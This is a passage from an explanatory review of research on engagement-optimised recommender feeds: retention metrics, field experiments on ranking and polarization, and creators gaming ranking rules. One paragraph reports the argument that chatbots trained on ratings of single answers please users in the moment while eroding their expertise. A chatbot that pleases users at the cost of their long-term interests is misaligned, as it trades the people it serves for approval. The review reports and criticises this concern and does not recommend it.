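Clicks on Pins seemed to be a good sign at first. But when the researchers divided clicks by the number of Pins shown and compared the result with each user's own recent habits, more clicking was associated with a lower chance of lasting return. Saves and long trails from one Pin to related ones were good signs under both methods. The model wasn't a strong predictor. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it would correctly pick the regular user about 65% to 70% of the time.

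The team built three kinds of label from this. The first adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a Pin in the session, giving less weight to later ones. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, a save right after the Pin counts as 1 and another three steps later counts as 0.73, for a total of 1.73. The second marks Pins that a user opens and closes almost at once without doing anything useful afterwards. The third marks engagement with a Pin unlike any of the user's established interests.

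The value formula gives a positive weight to predicted later actions and a negative weight to predicted very short looks. For new interests, the team instead doubled the weight of examples involving them in training. Wang and colleagues chose the formula's weights to improve measures related to retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. They then ran A/B tests on the home feed for about a month each.

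| Label | Change in successful sessions | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Very short looks | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.1% | +0.15% |

A session counts as successful if the user does at least one thing such as searching, saving a Pin or opening one. Rewarding later downloads and screenshots also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

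The penalty for short looks failed at its first launch, when it applied to any look under one second. The home feed's overall figures improved at first, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. For these users, a look of just over half a second often led to something useful, so the ranking had been penalising Pins they liked. The team then lowered the limit to half a second for them and kept it at one second for the most active users, and the trend turned positive for both groups.

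Wang and colleagues connect their labels to retention through a chain of associations. Deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions go with returning about two hours sooner. The correlation formula gives reason to be cautious about this kind of reasoning. Someone planning a wedding will save more, browse longer and come back sooner even if the ranking contributes nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on return times is observational. Their A/B tests are better evidence because they show that the new ranking itself brought slightly more people back, though only over about a month.

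### Whether retention measures value to users

All this work treats getting users to come back as the goal. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object that recommender companies moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", but mostly defined that value by what matters to the platform. Compulsive users also come back, so a feed could improve its retention by making people less able to stay away. Denton and colleagues say that optimising for retention often fails to address harms such as addiction, and can make them worse.

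Defenders reply that dissatisfied users leave. Zielnicki and colleagues rely on this claim when they argue that retention reflects benefit to users, and Facebook's notification trial is consistent with it.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user returns whether each visit is worth 5 to her or 0.1, and stays away only if she expects to lose by visiting. A platform can therefore use retention to check that it has not fallen below what users will tolerate, but not to measure how far above that level it is. Even that check may fail with real users, since habit or fear of missing out can keep them on an app they would rather do without.

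Retention is most informative about harms that users notice and resent, such as too many notifications, and least informative about harms that keep them coming back. It is also more informative when staying requires a decision. People can keep opening a free app without considering whether it is worth using. A Netflix subscriber who sees the monthly charge has a regular reason to consider this, although some forget to cancel.

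Denton and colleagues extend the argument to chatbots, which developers train largely on people's ratings of individual answers. An answer can please someone today while repeated use makes her worse at her job or less willing to repair a quarrel. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. Those specialists might well keep using the tool, and need it more as their skills faded, so it would score well on retention. Denton and colleagues argue that developers should measure such effects over months and years, but they don't test a way of doing so. They also accept that people disagree about what well-being is, and that a developer who overrides what users want now for their future good risks paternalism.

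A platform can look for compulsion among its returning users. When a change raises retention, the team can ask random samples from both test groups whether they want to use the app less, and offer them a time limit that is hard to override. If more of the returning users accept the limit under the new version, at least part of the gain in retention probably comes from weaker self-control. The team should also ask people who have left the same question.

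## Testing long-run outcomes in field experiments

A surrogate only forecasts a long-run outcome. To measure the outcome itself, researchers change what a random group of people see, wait, and compare that group with everyone else. Outside the laboratory, they do this in five main ways, which vary different steps of the chain.

| Design | What researchers change | Step where the change enters | Main weakness |
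|---|---|---|---|
| Test run with the platform | The ranking rule, on phones as well as computers | The metric | The company has to agree to the test |
| Paying users to switch feeds | Which of the platform's own feeds they use | The metric | Only existing feeds are available, and people may switch back |
| Browser extension | The posts in a live feed, as the page loads | The items, after the platform has applied its own metric | It doesn't reach phone apps |
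| Purpose-built feed or platform | The whole ranking rule | The metric | Users and posts may not resemble those on large platforms |
| Paid deactivation | Access to the app | Every step at once | It can't separate ranking from friends, layout or advertisements |

These experiments all change which posts people see, and people who see different posts also click and scroll differently. Each experiment therefore measures the combined effect of everything that follows from the change, not the effect of engagement alone.

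Most of the political experiments measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer". People rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the gap between the two ratings is their polarization in degrees.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Meta worked with outside academics to test changes to its feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Around 40,000 volunteers took part, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

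Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw different content. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. The share from politically opposed sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, because moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences took up more of the feed. Yet the researchers detected no change in affective polarization, disagreement on issues or political knowledge.

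Of two companion experiments on Facebook, one removed all reshared posts and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither detectably changed polarization, though removing reshares lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations. In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarization was below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. The experiments therefore rule out a large effect over these months, but not a small one.

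Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, said the company had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though he considered the studies rigorous. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

Iyer lists several explanations the researchers offered for the null results. Three months may be too short. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. Political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and they also get it elsewhere. Another possible explanation, suggested by a later experiment on X, is that the ranked feed's effects remain after someone turns it off.

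### Switching the algorithm on and switching it off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 3,760 had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,200 the chronological one. Having both groups let the researchers measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

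The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative or pro-Kremlin views, or more partisanship and polarization.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
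| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed on it considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. If turning the algorithm off reversed its effect, the combined index should have fallen by about 0.12 among people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large, so the researchers would very probably have detected such a fall.

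Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These follows continue to affect the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. The chronological feeds that people exposed to the algorithm would have seen at the end of the experiment contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of the other group.

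This could explain much of the null result at Meta. People who moved to a chronological feed in 2020 had already spent years with a ranked one, and they kept the friends, pages and groups it had helped them find. The experiment measured the effect of turning ranking off for long-standing users, but couldn't measure any effect ranking had already had on them.

The explanation isn't certain, because the two groups on X also differed before the experiment. Users of the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older, more often had a college education and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences left the asymmetry in place, but chronological users might also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as being more independent-minded. Researchers could remove this doubt by switching a random group of chronological users to the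 algorithm for two months and then switching half of them back.

The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Views changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly changed among Democrats.

### Hiding or adding hostile posts

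Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. X's algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news organisations and showed about a fifth more entertainment. The effects of such changes could cancel each other out. With a browser extension, researchers can change one kind of post while leaving the rest of the feed alone, and they don't need the platform's permission.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X with a browser extension in the summer of 2024. When a participant opened the For you feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. A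 post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to others' for a week.

According to the study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, hostile posts had made up about 11% of what participants saw. People who saw fewer of them became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly include zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the two experiments had separate control groups, and chance would seldom produce both of the opposite effects that the researchers had predicted.

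In ratings collected inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported it about 5 points higher. In the survey after the experiment, neither group's emotions differed detectably from its control group's. The change in warmth was still measurable, but the survey came only a day after the experiment ended.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The outcome still changed, so seeing the posts was apparently enough to change it, whereas in the simple form of the chain, engagement shapes outcomes. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in engagement. The repost rate was 1.07% among people shown more hostile posts and 0.52% in the control group, and even this difference wasn't statistically significant.

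### Five new rankings over six months

A one-week experiment can't show whether an effect fades as people get used to a new feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension gave each of 9,386 American adults either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Judges chose three of the alternatives from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two.

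| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated high for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
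| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure is the change in warmth towards opponents alone. In the Ranking Challenge, people became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own, so warmth towards opponents must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees. Some people would also not consider partisans liking their own side less to be a gain.

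The researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes. If the new feeds had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five rankers were in the direction of less polarization, which is some evidence of an effect, but weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide. The rankers shared one control group, so an unusually polarized control group would have made all five appear to reduce polarization.

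Time use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is therefore true only of X, though the losses on the other two platforms are small. The rise on X is evidence against the assumption that a platform's existing ranking already maximizes use.

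Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that challenges to one's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that these rankers may have removed posts people valued. A team considering Add News would have to weigh the reduction in polarization against the worse experience. Add News was originally meant to improve participants' knowledge of the news, but it had no detectable effect on it. The ranker that lowered toxic posts reduced polarization by about as much as Add News, without a significant fall in reported experiences.

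Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which makes bias in the comparison less likely, but the people who stayed may be unusually patient. The recruiters accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and the extension did not change the feeds on their phones. Martin Saveski, who worked on both browser-extension experiments, told the journalist Simon Makin that a version for apps would be technically more difficult.

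### Feeds that researchers built themselves

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They assigned each of 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and the third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

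The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly from other users'. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

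Because the researchers wrote all three ranking rules, they could say exactly what differed between the groups, which nobody outside X can do for X. But their engagement feed only imitated the feeds of large platforms, and Bluesky's users lean left. People can also think their network is hostile without becoming hostile themselves.

Some researchers build the entire platform. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how commonly others post moralised, emotional political content. A "bridging" algorithm, meant to favour content that appeals across political groups, reduced such content but made people underestimate how common some of it was. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes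 another experiment, in which a bridging algorithm sometimes increased agreement between liberals and conservatives, while a different algorithm improved the accuracy of their factual judgements.

### Leaving the platform altogether

If ranking has only a small effect on well-being, the effect of removing the whole app should be easier to detect. Before the 2020 election, researchers offered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users money to deactivate their accounts. About a quarter were paid $150 to stay off for six weeks, and the rest were paid $25 to stay off for one week. Both groups spent time off the app, so participants were less likely to report feeling better merely because they thought the researchers expected it.

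In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) combined answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into one index. The longer break improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. On average, the effects were equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so the Facebook break had a little over a fifth of the effect of a typical treatment.

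The gains were larger for Facebook users over 35 than for younger ones, and the largest Instagram effect, 0.111 standard deviations, was among women aged 18 to 24. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the figures need confirming.

The experiment mostly compared using one app with using others. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. The effect might be larger if people replaced the apps with sleep or company. The result also doesn't show how much of the effect came from ranking.

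Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor the Ranking Challenge detected an effect of ranking on well-being, but their experiments were probably too small to rule one out. A simple comparison needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If that were the effect of the whole app and ranking accounted for a fifth of it, the comparison would need about 109,000 in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier answers lowers these numbers, but the Ranking Challenge, which 3,739 people finished across six groups, would still be too small. Ranking could also have a larger effect than the whole app, if harm from ranking and benefit from contact with friends partly cancel out.

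*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of the same deactivation experiment. Leaving Facebook lowered knowledge of recent news events by 0.098 standard deviations. It may have made people slightly better at recognising false stories, though that effect wasn't significant. Political participation fell, mainly because people posted about politics and signed petitions online less often. Voter turnout didn't detectably change.

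### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of these studies have headlines about no effect on polarization and others about reducing it. The estimates themselves are closer together.

| Study | Change | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | About zero either way |
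| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards opponents |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | Up to about five months | −0.027 standard deviations; gap 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook | Five extra weeks | −0.031 standard deviations; not significant after adjustment |

The Ranking Challenge and the Facebook deactivation experiment produced almost the same estimate, but only one counts as statistically significant because the studies used different thresholds. Their indexes aren't identical, but the difference in significance doesn't mean the results contradict each other.

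The larger effects came from changes aimed at hostile content. A chronological feed changes who appears and in what order, and on Facebook it cut uncivil posts but added untrustworthy ones. Only about 6% of the content people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political, compared with about a third of the posts that participants in the X experiment saw. The same change to the ranking of political posts would therefore alter far more of the X feed. This may also explain why hiding hostile posts on X made people warmer towards opponents when switching off the whole algorithm didn't. Milli and colleagues' audit had found that the political tweets the algorithm chose made readers feel worse about the other side, but those tweets are only part of the feed.

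Attitudes are also harder to change than feeds. People form their views of a party over decades, from family, television and events as well as social media. Opinions about a current event, such as an investigation in the news that month, are less settled. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions of this kind but none on partisanship.

Experiments that use browser extensions probably underestimate the effect a new ranking would have if it reached every device. Suppose a participant does 40% of her scrolling on a computer and the effect is proportional to exposure. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would then become about 0.07 if the ranking also changed on her phone. This assumes that posts affect her equally on both devices, which nobody has tested here.

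All these experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals whose friends mostly keep the usual ranking. If a calmer feed makes someone share fewer insults, her friends benefit too, including any in the control group, so comparing the groups misses part of the effect. It also misses any change in what creators make. Researchers could capture some of this by assigning whole universities or towns to one feed, but they would then have far fewer independent units to compare. The deactivation studies have a similar limit, since a person who leaves Facebook while her friends stay loses touch with them.

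### What a small effect means for a large population

Defenders of small effects argue that they matter because a platform can apply a ranking to hundreds of millions of people at once. Suppose hostility towards the other party follows a bell curve, and a new ranking lowers everyone's hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. No individual would notice the change, but the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from 2.28% to 2.12%. In a population of 100 million, that is about 160,000 fewer very hostile people.

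The calculation assumes that the most hostile people respond as much as everyone else. They might respond less, because they are committed, or more, because their feeds contain more hostile posts. We can't tell which from an average. If only 5% of users were affected, an average effect of 0.03 would mean an effect of 0.6 on each, which is large. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups they compared, but their sample was too small to detect modest ones.

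Researchers also express these effects as years of rising polarization. Stray and colleagues divide their effect of 1.5 degrees by an average American increase of 0.6 degrees a year and get about two and a half years. Allcott and colleagues cite an increase of 0.021 standard deviations a year, and at that rate the effect Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 standard deviations, equals little more than one year. The comparison gives the size of the effect in familiar units, but it doesn't show that ranking caused the rise, which began decades before social media feeds existed.

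We don't know whether small effects accumulate. The Ranking Challenge suggests that an effect can last while the new ranking stays on, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts users follow can prolong it. But none of these experiments shows that ten years of a ranking has ten times the effect of one year. Repeated exposure might have less and less effect, or a friend's influence might add to it.

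*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that public debate exaggerates how much harmful content the average person sees, how far algorithms are responsible for it, and how much social media contributes to problems such as polarization. If this is right, we would expect experiments to find small average effects. But we would also expect small effects from short experiments on individuals if the long-run effect on a whole society were larger, so we can't tell from the experiments so far which view is correct.

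### Outcomes with and without causal evidence

| Outcome | Evidence from random assignment |
|---|---|
| What people see in the feed | Strong, from several platforms and designs |
| Time and activity on the platform | Strong for chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram; small and mixed for the newer rankings |
| Opinions on policies and current events | One experiment on X found effects of about 0.1 standard deviations |
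| Affective polarization | Two browser-extension experiments found small effects; chronological feeds had none that researchers could detect |
| Beliefs about how hostile other people are | One field experiment on Bluesky, supported by simulated platforms |
| Knowledge of the news | Leaving Facebook lowered it, and so did removing reshared posts from the feed; chronological feeds and the five newer rankings had no detectable effect |
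| Well-being | Leaving Facebook raised it slightly; the effect of ranking is unresolved |
| Support for political violence | The Ranking Challenge detected no effect |
| Effects over several years, or on children | None of these experiments measured them |

All these field experiments recruited American adults, and most did so during an election campaign. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to deactivate Facebook or Instagram completed the experiment. Researchers can reweight such a sample to match the age or politics of all users, but not their willingness to give up Facebook for $25 a week. People who would refuse that offer may depend on the app more than those who accepted, and what it shows them could help or harm them more.

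## Allowing for creators and users who adapt to the metric

The four-step chain treats the pool of items as fixed, but many of the people who make those items watch what the feed promotes and adapt to it. Suppose the video app starts ranking by minutes watched. A cook whose four-minute recipes used to do well sees ten-minute ones overtake them, so she opens her next video with a story about her grandmother to make it longer. Other cooks do the same. A year later, most of the recipes the app can choose from are padded, and that would remain true for a while even if the team went back to its old metric.

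When an author games a score, that is an example of adversarial Goodhart. When most authors change what they make to suit the metric, even users whose feeds don't use it are affected, because every feed draws on the same pool of items.

### Two creators competing for one viewer

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this competition as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality (*q*) and how much clickbait (*g*) to put into it. Clickbait here covers any trick that raises engagement and annoys users. In the simplest version:

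engagement = *q* + *g*

creator's cost = *q* + γ*g*

user's utility = *q* − *g*/*t* + α

A unit of quality takes one unit of effort to produce, and a unit of clickbait takes γ, which is always below 1. The user's tolerance for clickbait is *t*, and α is her utility from an item made with no effort. She rejects any item with a utility below zero, because she would be better off doing something else. The platform shows her the most engaging item she would accept, and its creator earns 1.

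The creators choose without seeing each other's work. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither creator could do better by changing only their own. The two can't both settle on the same item, because either could then win every time by adding slightly more to it. Instead, each picks at random from a range of items. The range can represent the mix of items in a market, even though real creators don't choose at random.

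Suppose clickbait is free (γ = 0) and *t* and α are both 1. The user then tolerates one unit of clickbait in an item of no quality, and one more for each unit of quality. In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then adds clickbait equal to that quality plus 1. An item with a quality of 0.6 has 1.6 units of clickbait, so the user's utility is 0.6 − 1.6 + 1 = 0. The item costs 0.6 to make and beats the rival's 60% of the time, so its creator breaks even, as with any other item in the range. If the creator added more clickbait, the user would reject the item, and adding less would mean losing to the rival more often without saving any money.

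Quality and clickbait rise together because viewers tolerate more clickbait when the content is better. They will forgive a lurid thumbnail on a well-researched documentary but not on a poorly researched one. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and clickbait costs something to produce, an item with more clickbait than another is never lower in quality.

The rule for choosing the winner changes what creators make. If the platform picks at random, neither creator gains from effort or clickbait, so both make the no-effort item. If it could rank by quality alone, they would compete on quality and not use clickbait. The table gives the expected values for the item shown, calculated from the model's equilibrium formulas.

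| Ranking rule | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, clickbait free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, clickbait half the price of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking gives the user better-made items than random selection does but leaves her worse off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users lost out because the platform made its content harder to stop consuming. Here, competition among creators alone eliminates the user's utility.

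Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection gives users more utility than engagement ranking whenever users are alike and a no-effort item is worth something to them (α above zero). That condition fits a feed of friends' snapshots better than a film service, since a film made without effort is worth nothing. When α is zero or less, both rules leave users with zero utility. Engagement ranking can do better than random selection when there are two kinds of user whose tolerance differs slightly. One likely reason is that an item just acceptable to the less tolerant user gives the more tolerant one positive utility.

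The second row of the table is relevant to whether platforms should publish their formulas. In the model, the average quality people see falls as clickbait gets harder to make, because creators who put more into tricks have less left for quality. The researchers infer that publishing a formula could raise quality by making the formula easier to game. But in this example, the user's utility rises from 0 to 0.08 as clickbait gets harder to make. The model's case for publishing therefore depends on measuring the quality of what people see instead of their utility.

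Engagement ranking doesn't always produce the most engagement either. If users differ widely in tolerance, creators specialise in one kind of user. Each creator can then win only a small audience, so they invest little. In that case, ranking by quality can produce more engagement, but a platform can't observe quality directly and would have to estimate it, for example from surveys.

The model's least realistic assumption is that users can judge an item before they consume it. Clickbait works because they can't, so a real user may get negative utility from many items, although she may also learn which creators to avoid.

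The researchers looked for a link between quality and clickbait in Milli and colleagues' Twitter survey of 1,730 people. They used an author's anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 among tweets chosen by the algorithm and 0.09 among those shown chronologically. But likes are a form of engagement, and the same pattern would appear if anger simply attracted likes, so this result hardly tests the claim about quality.

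### How publishers and parties responded to Facebook

In 2018 Facebook switched to a metric called "meaningful social interactions", which counted a substantial comment as worth many likes. Publishers and political parties said that they were changing what they made in response. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal documents that record this. In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about a post listing things that white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

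In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but in the end "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

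These are people's own accounts of why they acted, given to the company whose rules they wanted changed. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) compared the Polish claims with an analysis of post data by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, widely shared posts were more likely to be negative, whereas a mix had done well before. But the opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Facebook's report didn't name the party that described going to 80% negative posts, and the analysis covered only official pages, so the claim could still be true. The data give more support to the parties' account of what Facebook rewarded than to their account of how they responded.

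Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. The rise occurred over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people on those pages angrier under any ranking.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) took a broader measure in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They asked 1,115 American users which pages and groups they followed, then analysed about 187 million posts from a sample of those sources. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than a forecast from earlier trends in the first year after the 2018 change, and 22.1% higher by the fourth. The number of political posts barely changed, so if politics would otherwise have made up 18% of posts, its average over the decade, the first-year figure implies about 16% fewer non-political posts than expected.

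Zaman and colleagues used data on what Facebook pages and groups published, whether or not the posts appeared in anyone's feed. The fall in non-political posts therefore looks more like non-political pages posting less, which would be a change in the pool of posts available to rank, than like Facebook's ranking filtering those posts out, as the paper concludes. The evidence that Facebook caused the fall is moderate at best, since the forecast had no comparison group and the four years studied included a pandemic and a presidential election.

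Producers don't always make what the metric rewards. Facebook demoted news between 2021 and 2024, and reactions to news fell, but the supply of news apparently held up (*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, 2025). News organisations have other outlets and other reasons to publish. In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in 2020 and 2022. Tweets on divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got far more engagement than those on the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the subjects voters cared about, and those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them, partly because the gains shrank as a candidate raised such subjects more often.

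That finding concerns which topics politicians talk about, while the Polish and Spanish parties described how they talked. A candidate can keep talking about health care but become nastier about it. Creators probably respond most when the change takes little effort, such as changing their tone or a headline, and when they depend on one platform for their audience.

### Users who react for effect

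Users adapt too. Someone who wants more posts about beekeeping may like every one she sees, even the dull ones, and someone else may avoid liking a video he enjoyed because he doesn't want fifty more. People also try to influence what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately reacted, or held back from reacting, for this purpose. Some join organised campaigns to boost authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

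Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that predicts each person's tastes from those of similar people. Because it has data on only some reactions, it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the weak ones. A minority's unusual tastes can be among the patterns it drops, and the minority then gets the same popular items as everyone else. If enough majority users deliberately react to a niche item, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. But if those majority users do this too much, the recommender will treat them as niche fans and their own recommendations will get worse.

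The researchers simulated this on data from the book site Goodreads. They had 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books each add one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with older books by the niche authors. A recommender trained on the altered data served the niche readers significantly better, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulation shows that coordination can work, but it doesn't show that existing campaigns do, because the simulated campaign was very large and every participant followed the plan.

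Such a campaign makes engagement a less accurate record of taste, even when it improves recommendations. If 200 people love a novel and 800 others shelve it in solidarity, the count is five times its real following, although more readers who would love it may now find it. The platform has little reason to object, because the campaign also raises total engagement. People can also use the same methods to bury a book with bad reviews.

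To find out how much engagement is meant to steer recommendations, a platform could tell a random group of users that their likes won't affect anyone's recommendations for two weeks, and then actually ignore those likes. If the group's likes shift towards different items, users normally give some likes to influence the algorithm, and the platform should not read those as enjoyment.

### Why a small test can miss the effect of a launch

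An ordinary A/B test changes the feeds of a small share of viewers. Suppose a new ranking would cut the reach of padded recipes by 30% if it were used for all viewers. If it is used for only 1%, a cook whose audience is spread evenly loses 0.3% of her reach, which she won't notice. She keeps padding her recipes, and both groups in the test choose from the same padded recipes.

In the clickbait model, with free clickbait, such a test can miss the entire effect.

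| Change of ranking rule | Change in utility, small test | Change in utility, full launch |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement to quality | 0 | +1.67 |
| Engagement to random | 0 | +1 |
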